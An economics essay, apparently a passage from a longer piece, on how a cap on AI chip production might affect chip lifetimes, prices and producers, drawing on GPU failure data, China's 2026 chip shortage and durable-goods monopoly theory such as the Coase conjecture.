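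The failures first peaked at around three and a half years, and the two main types were typical signs of failing resistors on the circuit boards, so a bad batch of parts may explain much of the total. Cooling mattered too. According to Goedecke, over 95 percent of the processors in Titan's best-cooled cages survived for three years. After six years, more than 90 percent were still working in the lowest positions of those cages, but only a little over 60 percent in the highest.

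Titan's processors were much older than today's AI chips and drew less power. The records for newer chips are shorter, and many of them count interruptions instead of dead chips. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta training run on about 32,000 chips that had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers. Faults in the chips' memory caused 22.9 percent of the interruptions, and faults in their computing circuits caused 7.4 percent. Other causes included software bugs, network cables and routine maintenance. Counting every interruption as a dead server would therefore overstate the losses, at about 840 of every 1,000 servers in a year.

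Many of these interruptions need no repair. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026), which describes a system for restarting training quickly, cites a study of 19 large training jobs at ByteDance in which restarting on the same hardware solved 22.7 percent of failures. In another study, of a 256-chip cluster, restarts could solve 73 percent. Because that share varies so much, nobody can use the number of interruptions to work out how many chips die. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports a more worrying figure from IBM, which saw hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month, with many of the failures needing repair by the vendor. That figure includes faults that repairs could fix, so it is also higher than the rate at which chips die.

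Zeoli's much lower figure, under 1 percent of chips replaced a year, comes from the Delta cluster, whose chips were used less heavily than those in a commercial data centre. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, found that Delta's A100s were busy only about half the time and its H100s about a fifth of the time. Each chip has spare rows of memory that it can switch to when a row fails. Once the spares for a section of memory run out, the next fault there can disable the chip, and Delta's staff replace chips that keep producing such errors. A chip that has been used heavily for ten years could have few spares left, but Cui and colleagues had only two and a half years of data.

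It isn't clear that newer chips are more reliable. *RangeGuard* (2026), a paper on a method for correcting memory errors, gives failure rates of 5,600 per billion hours of operation for one generation of AI chip memory and 90 for the next, but the two rates measure different things. The first is the rate of memory errors in Huawei's chips, and the second is the rate at which memory errors interrupted a Meta training run. In a more direct comparison cited by Kim and colleagues, H100s had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per chip as A100s, perhaps partly because they had more than twice as much memory.

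So a realistic failure rate might be anywhere from 1 percent a year to several percent, and it could rise with age. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) has a useful way to combine failure with obsolescence. If chips fail at a rate λ and the survivors lose value at a rate g, the average chip delivers

$$S = \frac{1 - e^{-(\lambda + g)T}}{\lambda + g}$$

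years' worth of new-chip service over T years. The paper uses the formula for computing per watt, but it works for rental income too, before running costs.

With Titan's failure rate of 4 percent and obsolescence of 30 percent, a chip delivers 2.8 years' worth of service over ten years. Raising the failure rate to 9 percent lowers this only to 2.5, because most chips that fail late were no longer worth much. Without obsolescence, the chip delivers 8.2 years' worth at the lower failure rate and 6.6 at the higher. Owners have little to gain today from making chips last ten years, but better cooling, gentler use and repairs would be worth much more under a strict cap.

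China already has a repair industry for chips that owners can't easily replace. BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025) describes around a dozen small companies that mostly fix H100s and A100s. The Decoder adds that one of them handles up to 500 chips a month and tests them in a room with 256 servers. Another charges about 10 percent of a chip's original price, or about $1,200 for an A100 that cost $12,000. If that chip earns $0.90 an hour after running costs, it would earn back the repair fee in less than two months of continuous use.

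Repairers can't fix everything. A resistor on a circuit board should be fairly easy to replace, but the memory sits in the same package as the processor, so replacing it is probably much harder. GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) found Chinese repair shops salvaging valuable parts from dead boards. Under a cap, some broken chips would probably be used as spare parts for others. The regulator would have to decide whether new memory and boards for old chips count towards the cap, because a large enough supply of parts could be used to make extra chips.

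### China's shortage in 2026

China in 2026 is the closest thing to a test of what happens when new chips stop arriving. US law bars Nvidia from selling its best chips there, so many buyers had relied on smugglers. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought in computing power equal to about 660,000 H100s (range 290,000 to 1.6 million), roughly a third of China's total.

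Then most of the supply routes closed. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro, a server maker, over an alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme, and Taiwan and Malaysia began their own investigations. The United States had approved H200 exports, but Chinese customs blocked them. By June, when the A100 was six years old, a server with A100s cost as much as 600,000 yuan, up from about 200,000 in late 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, which draws on the Financial Times.

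Newer products became more expensive too, but by less. The price of the RTX 6000 Pro, a workstation card, went from about 50,000 yuan to as much as 130,000, and the price of a B300 server doubled to more than 8 million yuan. Reuters, in a story carried by The Standard, reported that the price of a B300 server in the United States rose only from about $500,000 to $550,000, so the shortage was mostly in China. The loss of smuggled chips wasn't the only cause of the price increases, because Chinese demand was also growing quickly and memory was expensive everywhere.

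During the shortage, old chips gained less than new ones outside China but more in China, at least until June. This was probably because Chinese buyers who couldn't find or afford a B300 turned to the A100s already in the country. New chips may have caught up since. In late November, *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reported offers of up to $3.4 million for a B300 server, five or six times the US price.

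Buyers in China also seem to have expected the shortage to last. Reuters reported that a B300 server cost about 7 million yuan there and rented for up to 190,000 yuan a month. A buyer would need about three years of rent to recover that price, even before running costs. The Financial Times found that rents in China were at or above US levels. If they were about equal, an American buyer paying $550,000 would need only 20 months. People wouldn't normally pay three years' rent for a server they expected to be nearly worthless by the end of that time. But buyers may have had other reasons to pay so much, such as wanting control of their own machines, and rents may have been slow to catch up.

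A worldwide cap could raise old-chip prices by more than this, because it would remove alternatives that Chinese buyers had. *China's AI chip buyers turn from Nvidia to local suppliers* (Li, 2026) describes spending shifting towards Chinese chips, though Huawei couldn't yet make enough of its newest one. Chinese companies could also rent Nvidia chips in other countries, although *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that Nvidia was restricting this by November. A worldwide cap would limit Huawei too, and would leave no uncapped country to rent from.

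The Chinese shortage could also have ended quickly. CNews' *Парадоксы мировой чиповой войны. Сотни тысяч дефицитных GPU Nvidia зависли в Гонконге* (2026) reported in November that hundreds of thousands of H200s were sitting unused in Hong Kong because Beijing wouldn't let them in. Anyone who paid triple for an A100 server risked a collapse in its price if Beijing let the H200s in. Nvidia also doesn't service restricted chips in China, which should make buyers more cautious about old ones. Under a legal cap, owners could presumably still get repairs from the manufacturer.

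Other differences suggest a cap would have a smaller effect. Smugglers charge for the risk of prison, which legal sellers under a cap wouldn't have to do. A cap might also allow millions of new chips a year, whereas China lost much of its supply within months. The prices come mainly from traders, who may quote their best sales. So the tripling is good evidence that old chips can become much more valuable when new ones are hard to get, but a poor guide to how much value they would gain under a cap. It also doesn't show how long owners will keep the chips. The repair shops are better evidence of that, and they were busy before the 2026 price rise.

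### What longer lives would do to the cap

MIRI's draft agreement restricts chip sales less strictly than sales of chipmaking equipment. The commentary on the website If Anyone Builds It explains that chip sales affect a country's AI capacity for a relatively short time, because chips typically last only a few years, while factories can keep making chips for many years. This reasoning makes sense in today's market, but a cap could weaken it by keeping chips in use longer.

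The number of chips in use eventually settles at the number made each year multiplied by the number of years they last. Suppose the world has 10 million chips that last four years on average. Replacing them takes 2.5 million new chips a year, so a regulator that wants to hold the total steady might set the cap at that number. But if the cap leads owners to keep their chips for ten years, the number in use will eventually rise to 25 million. Total computing power would grow even more under a cap on the number of chips, because the new chips would be faster than the old ones.

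The extra chips would compete with new ones, and they would also make it more dangerous if the agreement broke up. MIRI worries especially about a country that joins, builds its own supply chain for AI chips and then withdraws. If chips last ten years, they pose a similar risk, because a country that leaves would have more of them and they would stay useful for longer.

The regulator could avoid this by allowing new chips only as old ones go out of service. MIRI's draft already provides for tracking chips, so inspectors could check which ones owners had retired. But this rule would in practice turn the production cap into a cap on the stock of chips, so owners would again have a reason to scrap working chips to make room for faster ones.

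## Why might the seller of a durable good undercut itself?

If chips last longer, producers must sell new ones to customers who still have more of the old ones. Economists have studied this problem since 1972, usually by modeling a monopolist. Even without rivals, a monopolist competes with itself, because buyers can use units it sold earlier or wait for it to lower its price.

### Coase's argument

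In *Durability and Monopoly* (1972), the economist Ronald Coase considered someone who owns all the land in the United States and wants to sell it. Land is a convenient example because it costs the owner nothing to produce and never wears out.

The owner starts, like any monopolist, with the price that brings in the most money. Suppose people buy half the land at that price. A baker could charge the same price tomorrow, because customers eat the bread and come back, but people who have bought land have no reason to return. The unsold half earns nothing, and the remaining buyers would pay something for it, though less than the first price. So the owner cuts the price and sells some more, and then has the same reason to cut it again. The price keeps falling towards the cost of production, which is zero for the land.

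Buyers can follow this reasoning too, so someone willing to pay the first price will wait if they expect a cut soon. To sell anything today, the owner must charge little more than buyers expect to pay tomorrow, and tomorrow's price depends in the same way on the price the day after. An owner who can change prices quickly therefore has to start with a price near cost, and sells almost everything at once, "in the twinkling of an eye", as Coase put it.

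This is the Coase conjecture. The landowner has no competitors, but McAfee and Wiseman (2008) explain in *Capacity Choice Counters the Coase Conjecture* that buyers can wait and buy from the same owner later. Each price cut makes sense when the owner makes it, but the owner would be better off if it could rule out the later cuts from the start. Economists call this ability commitment.

### An example with two years

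Jeremy Bulow's *Durable-Goods Monopolists* (1982) studies the problem with only two periods, which makes every step easier to follow. In this example, which uses invented numbers, a company makes a machine that costs nothing to produce, lasts exactly two years and works equally well in both. Machines go to the most valuable uses first, so the first is worth almost $100 a year and each further one is worth slightly less. When Q machines are in use, the last one is worth 100 − Q dollars a year to its user. Money next year is worth as much as money now.

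Suppose the company rents the machines out. They all rent for the value of the last one, so Q machines bring in Q × (100 − Q) dollars a year. That comes to $2,400 with 40 machines, $2,500 with 50 and $2,400 with 60. The company does best by renting out 50 machines at $50 a year each, which earns it $5,000 over the two years.

Now suppose the company sells the machines but can commit to making no more in the second year. It sells 50. Buyers expect each machine to be worth $50 in each year, so they pay $100 per machine, which amounts to two years' rent in advance, and the company again earns $5,000.

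Without that commitment, the company has a reason to make more machines in the second year. It has already sold 50, and the best remaining use is worth just under $50. If it sells q more, the price is 50 − q, and its income is highest when it sells 25 at $25 each, for an extra $625. The additional machines cut the value of a year's use from $50 to $25, which costs the owners of the first 50 machines a total of $1,250. The company doesn't bear that loss because it has already sold those machines. If it had rented them out instead, it would bear the loss itself and so would not make more.

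But first-year buyers who see this coming will pay only $75 instead of $100, because they expect the machine to be worth $50 in the first year and $25 in the second. The company would then earn $3,750 in the first year and $625 in the second, or $4,375 in all.

It can do a little better by selling fewer machines at the start. If it sells q₁ in the first year, it will later sell half of the remaining 100 − q₁, at a price of (100 − q₁)/2. A first-year buyer pays for one year at 100 − q₁ and another at half that. The company's total income is therefore

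$$\frac{3}{2}\,q_1(100-q_1)+\frac{1}{4}(100-q_1)^2$$

The two terms are income from the first year and income from the second. The total is highest when 100 − 2.5q₁ = 0, so the company sells 40 machines in the first year. Buyers value the first year's use at $60 and expect the second year's to be worth $30, so they pay $90 per machine. In the second year, the company sells 30 more at $30 each.

| | First-year sales | Second-year sales | Total profit |
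|---|---|---|---|
| Rents out 50 machines | – | – | $5,000 |
| Sells, bound to make no more | 50 at $100 | none | $5,000 |
| Sells 50 first, not bound | 50 at $75 | 25 at $25 | $4,375 |
| Sells the best number first, not bound | 40 at $90 | 30 at $30 | $4,500 |

The company earns $500 less, a tenth of its profit, because it cannot commit. Its customers gain $750 in total, because the 20 extra machines in use in the second year (70 instead of 50) outweigh the ten fewer in the first.

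Nobody in this example resells a machine, but the old machines still lower the price of new ones. The 40 machines sold in the first year already serve the most valuable uses, so nobody would pay more than $60 for another. A second-hand market wouldn't change the numbers, because the first buyers still value a machine most in the second year.

Google resembles the company that rents out its machines, and Nvidia is closer to the one that sells them. A legal cap might give Nvidia the commitment it would otherwise lack.

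### What economists have proved

The loss in the two-year example is modest because the company gets only one chance to undercut itself. The loss grows when it can change its price more often. Gul, Sonnenschein and Wilson (1985), in *Foundation of Dynamic Monopoly and the Coase Conjecture*, work through a case that Nancy Stokey had already solved, in which the good lasts for ever and the seller can keep changing its price indefinitely. Suppose the good costs nothing to make and that the most buyers would pay to own one is spread evenly between $0 and $100. A seller that could fix its price for ever would charge $50. If it can't, its opening price is

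$$p_0 = 100\times\frac{\sqrt{1-\delta}}{1+\sqrt{1-\delta}}$$

where δ is what a dollar received at the next price change is worth today. The more often the seller can change its price, the closer δ gets to 1 and the closer the opening price gets to zero. With an interest rate of 10 percent a year, the formula gives these results.

| How often the price can change | Opening price | Share of full monopoly profit |
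|---|---|---|
| Never | $50 | 100% |
| Every year | $23 | 46% |
| Every month | $8 | 16% |
| Every day | $1.60 | 3% |

Gul and his co-authors proved that the same thing happens with almost any demand curve. The seller's opening price approaches cost as the time between price changes approaches zero. Their proof assumes a single seller, a constant cost per unit, a good that never wears out, and a great many small buyers, with no new ones arriving later. It also assumes that buyers respond only to the current price, not to the seller's past behaviour. Economists call such buyer behaviour stationary, and several of the exceptions to the conjecture depend on dropping this assumption.

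The price doesn't always fall to cost. In a smaller example from Gul and colleagues, a good costs nothing to make, half the buyers would pay $3 for it and half would pay $1, and a dollar at the next price change is worth 50 cents now. The seller charges $2 and then $1. The keener buyers accept the first price because it leaves them $1 better off, and the $2 they would gain by waiting is also worth only $1 now. If the wait were so short that a later dollar was worth 99 cents, they would pay only $1.02 at first. The price would then start close to the $1 that the other buyers will pay, which is still above cost. A seller can therefore earn a lot without any commitment if even its least keen customers value the good well above what it costs to make.

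### Why real sellers keep some of their power

Taken literally, the conjecture implies that many patents and copyrights are nearly worthless, which is clearly false. Tim Groseclose and Alex Tabarrok tested it on e-books, which seem close to the ideal case. An e-book lasts forever and costs almost nothing to copy, readers can rarely resell it, and the publisher can change its price at any time. The researchers estimated the cost of supplying an e-book from the prices of out-of-copyright books. In Marginal Revolution's *A Beautiful Theory Falls to Ugly Data* (2026), Tabarrok reports that e-books kept selling over many periods, and that their prices started well above cost and didn't fall steadily.

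The two researchers disagree about why. Tabarrok thinks companies find it easy to commit to a price, as they commit to many other things. Groseclose prefers a theory by Simon Board and Marek Pycia, in which people who find a book too expensive borrow or buy something else and never return, so no one is left waiting for the publisher to lower its price. Their data can't show who is right. E-books are also very different from chips, but the test is good evidence that a seller can keep its prices up even when it could easily cut them.

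Several other explanations fit chips better than e-books. *The Durable Goods Monopolist and Consistency with Increasing Costs* (Kahn, 1986) models a seller whose unit costs rise when it produces faster. Coase's landowner could sell all the country's land at once, but a manufacturer that tried to supply every buyer at once would need overtime, extra suppliers and scarce materials. It does better to spread production out, and because buyers know this, they have less to gain by waiting. Even so, Kahn's seller produces more at every moment than it would if it could commit to a production plan, and it eventually produces as much as a competitive market would. Its profit is positive but lower than with commitment.

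Nvidia couldn't have flooded the market with chips in 2026 because TSMC's most advanced lines were short of capacity.

McAfee and Wiseman make a similar argument about factories. In their model, the seller pays for the capacity to produce a given number of units a month and can add more at any time. Once few buyers remain, extra capacity would cost more than it earned, however cheap it was. Buyers can reason backwards from that point and conclude that the seller won't expand later, so prices will fall only slowly. In effect, a small factory commits the seller to keeping the good scarce. McAfee and Wiseman prove that the seller earns at least 29.8 percent of the full monopoly profit, even when capacity costs almost nothing.

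The 29.8 percent is a worst case across many shapes of demand. When buyers' values are spread evenly from $0 to $100, the best choice of capacity earns about 56 percent of the monopoly profit. At an interest rate of 10 percent, though, the seller would take more than 25 years to supply everyone, which is hard to believe of any electronics company. *Production Capacity for Durable Goods* (McAfee, 2001), an earlier paper with a simpler model, also found very long times, at least a decade for a factory that takes three years to pay for itself. McAfee noted that mobile phones and video recorders had spread much faster, and suggested that competition between makers was one reason. Costly factories probably give sellers some protection against undercutting themselves, but the models exaggerate how slowly a seller would want to supply the market.

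### Reputation and the kind of buyers

A seller could also keep its prices up by building a reputation. In the model in Ausubel and Deneckere's *Reputation in Bargaining and Durable Goods Monopoly* (1989), the seller can start with a high price and lower it very slowly. If it ever cuts faster than expected, buyers conclude that it can't control itself and refuse to pay much more than cost from then on. The seller avoids the quick cut because it would lose its later profit. If the seller can change its price frequently, any profit from zero up to the full monopoly level is possible.

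Such a wide range makes it impossible to predict what a particular seller will earn. The argument also works only if some buyers value the good at barely more than it costs, so that the seller always has some customers left. Karp (1995), in *Depreciation Erodes the Coase Conjecture*, finds the argument implausible because it requires a huge number of separate buyers to change their minds completely, all at once, in response to one small price cut.

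That objection is weaker for AI chips, because five companies own most of the world's AI computing power and they follow Nvidia's plans closely. Having so few buyers also undermines Coase's argument itself. Bagnoli, Salant and Swierzbinski (1989), in *Durable-Goods Monopoly with Discrete Demand*, found that the conjecture can fail when the number of buyers is finite. The seller can keep its price at the most its keenest customer would pay until that customer buys. The customer gains nothing by waiting, since the price won't fall until it buys. The seller then does the same with the next keenest customer.

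Real chip buyers wouldn't give in so easily. Each wants hundreds of thousands of chips and could delay part of an order to push the price down. It isn't clear which side would have more influence over the price, but neither is in the position of Coase's landowner, who sells to many separate buyers.

Coase's argument also assumes that the seller has no rivals, but Nvidia has some. Rivals could push prices down faster, but they don't have to. According to a note in Gul and colleagues' paper, Gul proved that with two or more sellers almost any level of total profit is possible. Profits can stay high if each seller fears that the others would retaliate if it cut its price first.

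Sobel (1991), in *Durable Goods Monopoly with Entry of New Consumers*, found that new customers arriving every year only partly solve the problem, even though the seller can always charge them the full price. For example, suppose that each year ten people arrive who would pay $100 for a good that costs nothing to make, and ten who would pay $40. In the first year the seller earns $1,000 by charging $100 and $800 by charging $40, so it charges $100. By the second year, ten of the poorer customers are left over from the first, so a price of $40 would attract thirty people and bring in $1,200. The longer the seller keeps charging $100, the more people are waiting and the more tempting a sale becomes. People willing to pay $100 can see the sale coming, and some of them will wait for it.

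Sobel showed that if everyone is patient, the seller can still earn almost as much as it could by committing to future prices, but only if buyers respond to its past behaviour. If they look only at the current state of the market, frequent price changes bring the price down to about what the least keen buyers will pay, as before. New demand gives the seller more to lose from a bad reputation, but doesn't keep prices high on its own.

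Fast growth postpones the price cut. If the number of newcomers doubled every year, a price of $40 in the second year would bring in $2,000, the same as a price of $100. Demand for AI computing has been growing quickly, so chip producers have had little reason to cut prices to win customers who turned down last year's price. That could change if growth slowed.

### Goods that wear out

This argument assumes that the good lasts forever. Once Coase's landowner has sold half the land, the landowner can earn more only by cutting the price. The maker of a good that wears out can keep selling replacements at the high price. A price cut would win new customers, but it would also reduce what the maker earns on every later replacement.

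How much this helps depends on how fast the good wears out. Suppose a market has 50 customers who would pay $100 for a machine and 50 who would pay $40. The first 50 already own one. A machine costs nothing to make, and a dollar next year is worth 90 cents now. The seller can keep the price at $100 and sell only replacements, or cut it to $40 and sell to everyone. The table shows the present value of all the seller's future income in each case, using a comparison from *Dynamic Durable Goods Monopoly and Market Power* (2020).

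| Machines that fail each year | Keep the price at $100 | Cut the price to $40 |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $2,000 |
| 10% | $5,000 | $5,800 |
| 30% | $15,000 | $13,400 |

With 30 percent failing, the seller replaces 15 machines a year for $1,500, and that income is worth $15,000 in all. Cutting the price sells 65 machines at once for $2,600, followed by 30 replacements a year for only $1,200. So the seller keeps its price up without any promise or reputation. With 10 percent failing, it sells only five replacements a year, and the cut pays better. (A machine that fails sooner is also worth less to its buyer, but this lowers both prices in the same proportion, so it doesn't change which choice is better.)

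Karp found something similar in a more general model, where the seller can change its price at any moment and buyers respond only to the number of units in use. If a unit's yearly value is again 100 − Q and it costs nothing to make, the smallest number of units at which the market can settle stably is

$$Q = 100\times\frac{r+w}{r+2w}$$

where r is the interest rate and w the share of units that wear out each year. By "stably" Karp means that the market ends up at the same number even if it starts from a different one. A seller with full commitment would keep 50 units in use. At an interest rate of 10 percent, one without it could do no better in the long run than the following.

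| Units that wear out each year | Smallest stable number in use | Yearly value of the last unit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | $0 |
| 4% | 78 | $22 |
| 10% | 67 | $33 |
| 30% | 57 | $43 |

In the best outcomes for the seller, even a little wear makes a difference, and a lot of wear brings the seller close to the 50 units it would choose with commitment. But Karp shows that many others are possible, including one in which the price falls all the way to cost, so wear can let a seller keep its power but doesn't guarantee it.

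*Imperfect durability and the Coase conjecture* (Deneckere and Liang, 2008) studied a good whose units fail at random. When units fail slowly, the only possible outcome is the one Coase predicted. When they fail fast enough, the only possible outcome is that the seller keeps its full monopoly power. At rates in between, either can happen. *Durable Good Monopolies with Rational Expectations and Replacement Sales* (Bond and Samuelson, 1984) found that a seller that has to wait between price changes will keep fewer units in use than a competitive market would, so that later replacement sales stay profitable.

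Replacement sales matter to real manufacturers too. McAfee's 2001 paper contrasts colour televisions with CB radios, the two-way radios popular with American drivers in the 1970s. Colour televisions took more than a decade to reach most American homes, and by then enough early sets needed replacing to keep sales from falling. Nearly everyone who wanted a CB radio had one within about five years, and sales collapsed in 1977.

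If wear protects sellers, they may want their products to wear out sooner. Bulow showed in *An Economic Theory of Planned Obsolescence* that a monopolist would choose an uneconomically short life for its goods, even though customers pay less for goods that won't last. In Karp's model, shortening a product's life makes sense only for a seller that can't commit to its future output, because it may gain more from replacement sales than it loses on the price of each unit. A seller that can commit can keep the good scarce without making it wear out sooner.

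AI chips don't wear out quickly. Even at the Titan supercomputer's failure rate of about 4 percent a year, wear would give a chip producer only a little protection. Obsolescence has probably protected producers much more. It brings customers back much as breakage does, since a cloud company whose A100s all still work may buy B200s anyway.

Obsolescence gives a producer weaker protection against undercutting itself than physical wear at the same speed would, because obsolete chips, unlike broken ones, can still be rented out. But a producer whose next chip is much better than its last can sell to the same customers again without first cutting its price to reach poorer customers.

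If a cap slowed obsolescence, customers could wait longer to buy, and selling chips would become a little more like selling land. Producers would then have more reason to undercut themselves, unless the limit on output prevented it.

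## Would a cap spare producers that problem?

A seller that can't promise to stop producing could benefit from a law that stops it. Artists who print lithographs sometimes destroy the plate after a set number of copies, so that buyers know no more will follow. *The optimal suppression of a low-cost technology by a durable-good monopoly* (Karp and Perloff, 1994) gives this as an example of a capacity limit that works as a commitment. Nvidia can't commit in this way, because it can always order more chips from TSMC. A production cap would limit those orders, but whether it raised Nvidia's profit would depend on what it limited and when.

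### What the limit counts

In the two-year example, the company that sells machines earns $4,500 if it can't commit and $5,000 if it can. If the law allows only 50 machines to exist, buyers know that no more can follow, so the company sells all 50 in the first year at $100 each and earns the full $5,000. Any stock cap from 35 to 70 machines leaves the company better off than no cap. Under a stricter cap, it loses more from lost sales than it gains from the commitment. With a cap of 20, for example, it can charge $160 a machine but earns only $3,200. A regulator worried about AI would choose the cap for safety reasons and could easily choose one outside the range that helps producers.

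If the law instead sets no limit in the first year and allows only 10 new machines in the second, the company does almost as well. A limit of 30 machines in each year, however, leaves the company no better off. Buyers pay more because fewer machines are in use in both years, but the company sells ten fewer in the first year, when each sale earns the most.

| Limit | First-year sales | Second-year sales | Total profit |
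|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 at $90 | 30 at $30 | $4,500 |
| 50 machines in existence | 50 at $100 | none | $5,000 |
| 10 in the second year only | 45 at $100 | 10 at $45 | $4,950 |
| 30 in each year | 30 at $110 | 30 at $40 | $4,500 |

If the limit is the same every year, the company can't earn more than it does at 30 machines a year. It earns $4,375 at 25 a year and $4,000 at 20. This is bad for producers, because MIRI's draft agreement would set a yearly limit, and manufacturers' quotas would probably work similarly. Producers would prefer a cap that starts later. But in the example, the delayed limit leads the company to sell 45 machines in the first year instead of 40, so more are in use before the limit takes effect.

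A unit cap would also be a weaker commitment than a performance-weighted one. If each second-year machine did twice the work of the old model, a limit of 10 machines would add as much capacity as 20 old ones, and the company would earn $4,800 instead of $4,950. Karp and Perloff found a more extreme case, in which a producer might use an expensive production process to convince buyers that its output will stay low. If buyers know that it could switch to a process that is cheaper at low output, they expect the switch, and the expensive process provides no commitment at all. Chip buyers know that faster chips are coming, so they wouldn't expect a unit cap to keep computing power scarce for long.

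### When buyers lose little by waiting

A yearly limit can raise profit if buyers lose less by waiting than they do in the two-year example, where someone who waits a year misses half of the machine's life. Suppose instead that each of 100 buyers places a single value on owning the good, and that these values are spread evenly from $0 to $100. Buying one period later reduces the value to the buyer by only 10 percent, and income the seller receives one period later also counts for 10 percent less.

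With no limit, the seller sells only about 15 units in the first period, at $47 each, because so many buyers wait for a lower price. It then sells 42 at $42 each. Its total profit is about $2,327.

With a limit of 25 sales in each period, buyers expect a second-period price of $50, because the seller can charge that and still sell all 25. They gain less by waiting, so they will pay $52.50 in the first period. The seller's profit rises to about $2,438, close to the $2,500 it would earn with full commitment. The limit even raises first-period sales, from 15 to 25.

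Boyce, Church and Vojtassak (2012), in *Capacity Constraints in Durable Goods Monopoly*, studied this kind of limit in a two-period model where the keenest buyers get the goods first. If the future counts almost as much as the present, output rises over time without a limit, as in the example with 15 and 42 sales. A capacity limit then raises profit by holding back the later output. If the future counts for less, output falls over time, though a limit that binds in both periods may still raise profit. When buyers' values are spread evenly, as in both examples here, setting the same limit in both periods raises profit only if a buyer who waits keeps more than half of the good's value. With the two-year machine, that buyer keeps exactly half.

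AI chips today may be close to that line too. In the earlier example, where a chip's rental income falls by 30 percent a year, the first year's earnings make up about half of the chip's value. If the income falls by only 10 percent a year, they make up about a quarter. So a cap that slowed obsolescence would reduce what buyers lose by waiting, which would make a yearly limit more useful to producers. If a buyer who waits loses a quarter of the good's value, the best equal limit raises profit by 5 or 6 percent in the two-period example.

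A constant yearly limit slows a seller's sales but doesn't stop them. McAfee and Wiseman point out that a seller with fixed capacity loses money both because its most eager customers have to wait and because it eventually sells to everyone anyway. They suggest that a seller might earn more if it could shrink its capacity over time, selling quickly to the most eager customers and slowly to the rest. A cap that became stricter every year would have a similar effect.

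### Do chip makers have the problem now?

Coase's landowner has plenty of land left over and customers waiting for a lower price, whereas AI chip makers in 2026 mostly had customers waiting for chips. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in November 2025 that demand for its 3-nanometre wafers was three times what it could supply, according to *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer for the United States?* (2026) by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. Some of TSMC's customers were reportedly offering double the normal price. Micron, one of the three main memory makers, could meet only a half to two-thirds of demand.

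When capacity is this short, a producer that sells a chip cheaply to one customer gives up a sale to another who would pay more. IFP estimates that making 100,000 H200s could delay about 75,000 of the more powerful B200s, because the two chips use the same memory. In March 2026 Nvidia reportedly moved capacity from H200s to its next generation of chips, Vera Rubin.

Nvidia did have chips left over. Its recorded sales of H100s and H200s fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025, when it had about 700,000 H200s in stock. H200s still sold online for $30,000 to $34,000, and Chinese buyers were reportedly offered them at about $27,000, although by Coase's reasoning Nvidia should have cut the price until they were gone. Large customers negotiate in private and may have paid less. Nvidia could also hope to sell the stock in China, where buyers had ordered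 more than two million. Even so, Nvidia doesn't seem to have lost control of its prices.

Growing demand also makes it easier for a seller to keep prices up. In *Durable-Goods Monopoly with Varying Demand*, Board (2008) worked out the most profitable prices when the number of new buyers changes over time. Because buyers can wait, the seller earns the most by raising prices quickly when demand grows and lowering them slowly when it weakens.

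If growth slowed, a yearly cap could help producers. In the earlier example based on Sobel's model, so many poorer customers are waiting by the second year that a sale at $40 would bring in more than charging the ten keen newcomers $100. If the law allowed only ten goods a year, the sale would bring in $400 instead of $1,000, so the seller would never hold one. The cap works so well in this example because it matches the number of keen customers who arrive each year.

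In theory, Nvidia's rivals could also help keep prices high. Gul (1987), in *Noncooperative Collusion in Durable Goods Oligopoly*, showed that companies that can change their prices very often can together earn as much as a monopolist that can fully commit to its future prices. Ausubel and Deneckere (1987), in *One is Almost Enough for Monopoly*, found nearly the same result. They also found that the possibility of a new competitor can alone let a monopolist behave as if it had made that commitment.

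Unlike a lone seller, each company fears that rivals will retaliate if it cuts its price first. When rivals can respond almost at once, a company gains very little from a cut, and buyers who understand this stop waiting for prices to fall.

But these results show only that high prices are possible, and a price war is possible too. Chip makers would find it hard to police an understanding to keep prices high, because each sells a different chip and negotiates many of its prices in private. If the capacity shortage ends, ordinary competition seems more likely. In McAfee's 2001 model, where each company chooses the size of its factory, the market fills up sooner with more companies.

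A cap would hold back all these rivals at once, so producers might gain from it even if none of them had Coase's problem. *Durability and strategic trade* (Driskill and Horowitz, 1996) gives some support for this, using a model of two companies from different countries that compete in a third country. If the companies sell a durable good, a government does best to tax its own company's output, but if they lease it, a subsidy is best. So restraint seems to suit a company that sells, like Nvidia, better than one that rents, like Google. But a tax on one company differs from a worldwide cap, and neither company in the model competes with dozens of cloud companies that rent out its chips.

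Coase's problem seems small for chip makers today, so they would gain little from a cap that solved it. If producers gained from a cap in its first years, it would be mainly because chips were scarce and their rivals couldn't expand.

The problem could grow as producers add capacity. Samsung planned to expand its output of AI memory by nearly half by the end of 2026, and new factories from SK Hynix and Micron should reach mass production in 2027 at the earliest. Anyone who buys a chip to use for five years already has to guess how many more producers will make in that time. A cap could reassure buyers, but only if they expected it to last.

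### What if buyers doubt that the cap will last?

Suppose the law forbids any production in the second year of the two-year example, but buyers see an even chance that the government will lift the ban. The company does best by selling about 46 machines in the first year at $94 each. It earns $4,712 on average, which is less than halfway from $4,500 to $5,000.

If the ban stays, the company earns only $4,349, less than if there had never been a ban, because buyers paid a lower price in case it was lifted. If the government lifts it, the company sells another 27 machines at $27 each and earns $5,074 in total. So once it has sold the first machines, the company would gain about $725 from repeal, at the expense of customers who had paid extra because the ban might keep machines scarce.

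A chip maker that gained from a cap this year could have good reason to lobby for a looser one next year. Buyers would expect this and pay less from the start. This is Coase's problem again, except that the company has to persuade the government before it can make more chips and undercut its earlier sales.

*Uncertain Commitment Power in a Durable Good Monopoly* (Seres, 2024) studies a seller whose customers don't know whether it is committed to its prices. The seller earns more when customers think it is more likely to be committed, whether or not it really is. But if it does cut its price later, the cut is also larger, because more people have already bought. In a variant closer to a political decision, the seller learns whether it is committed only after its first sales, and it starts with a lower price.

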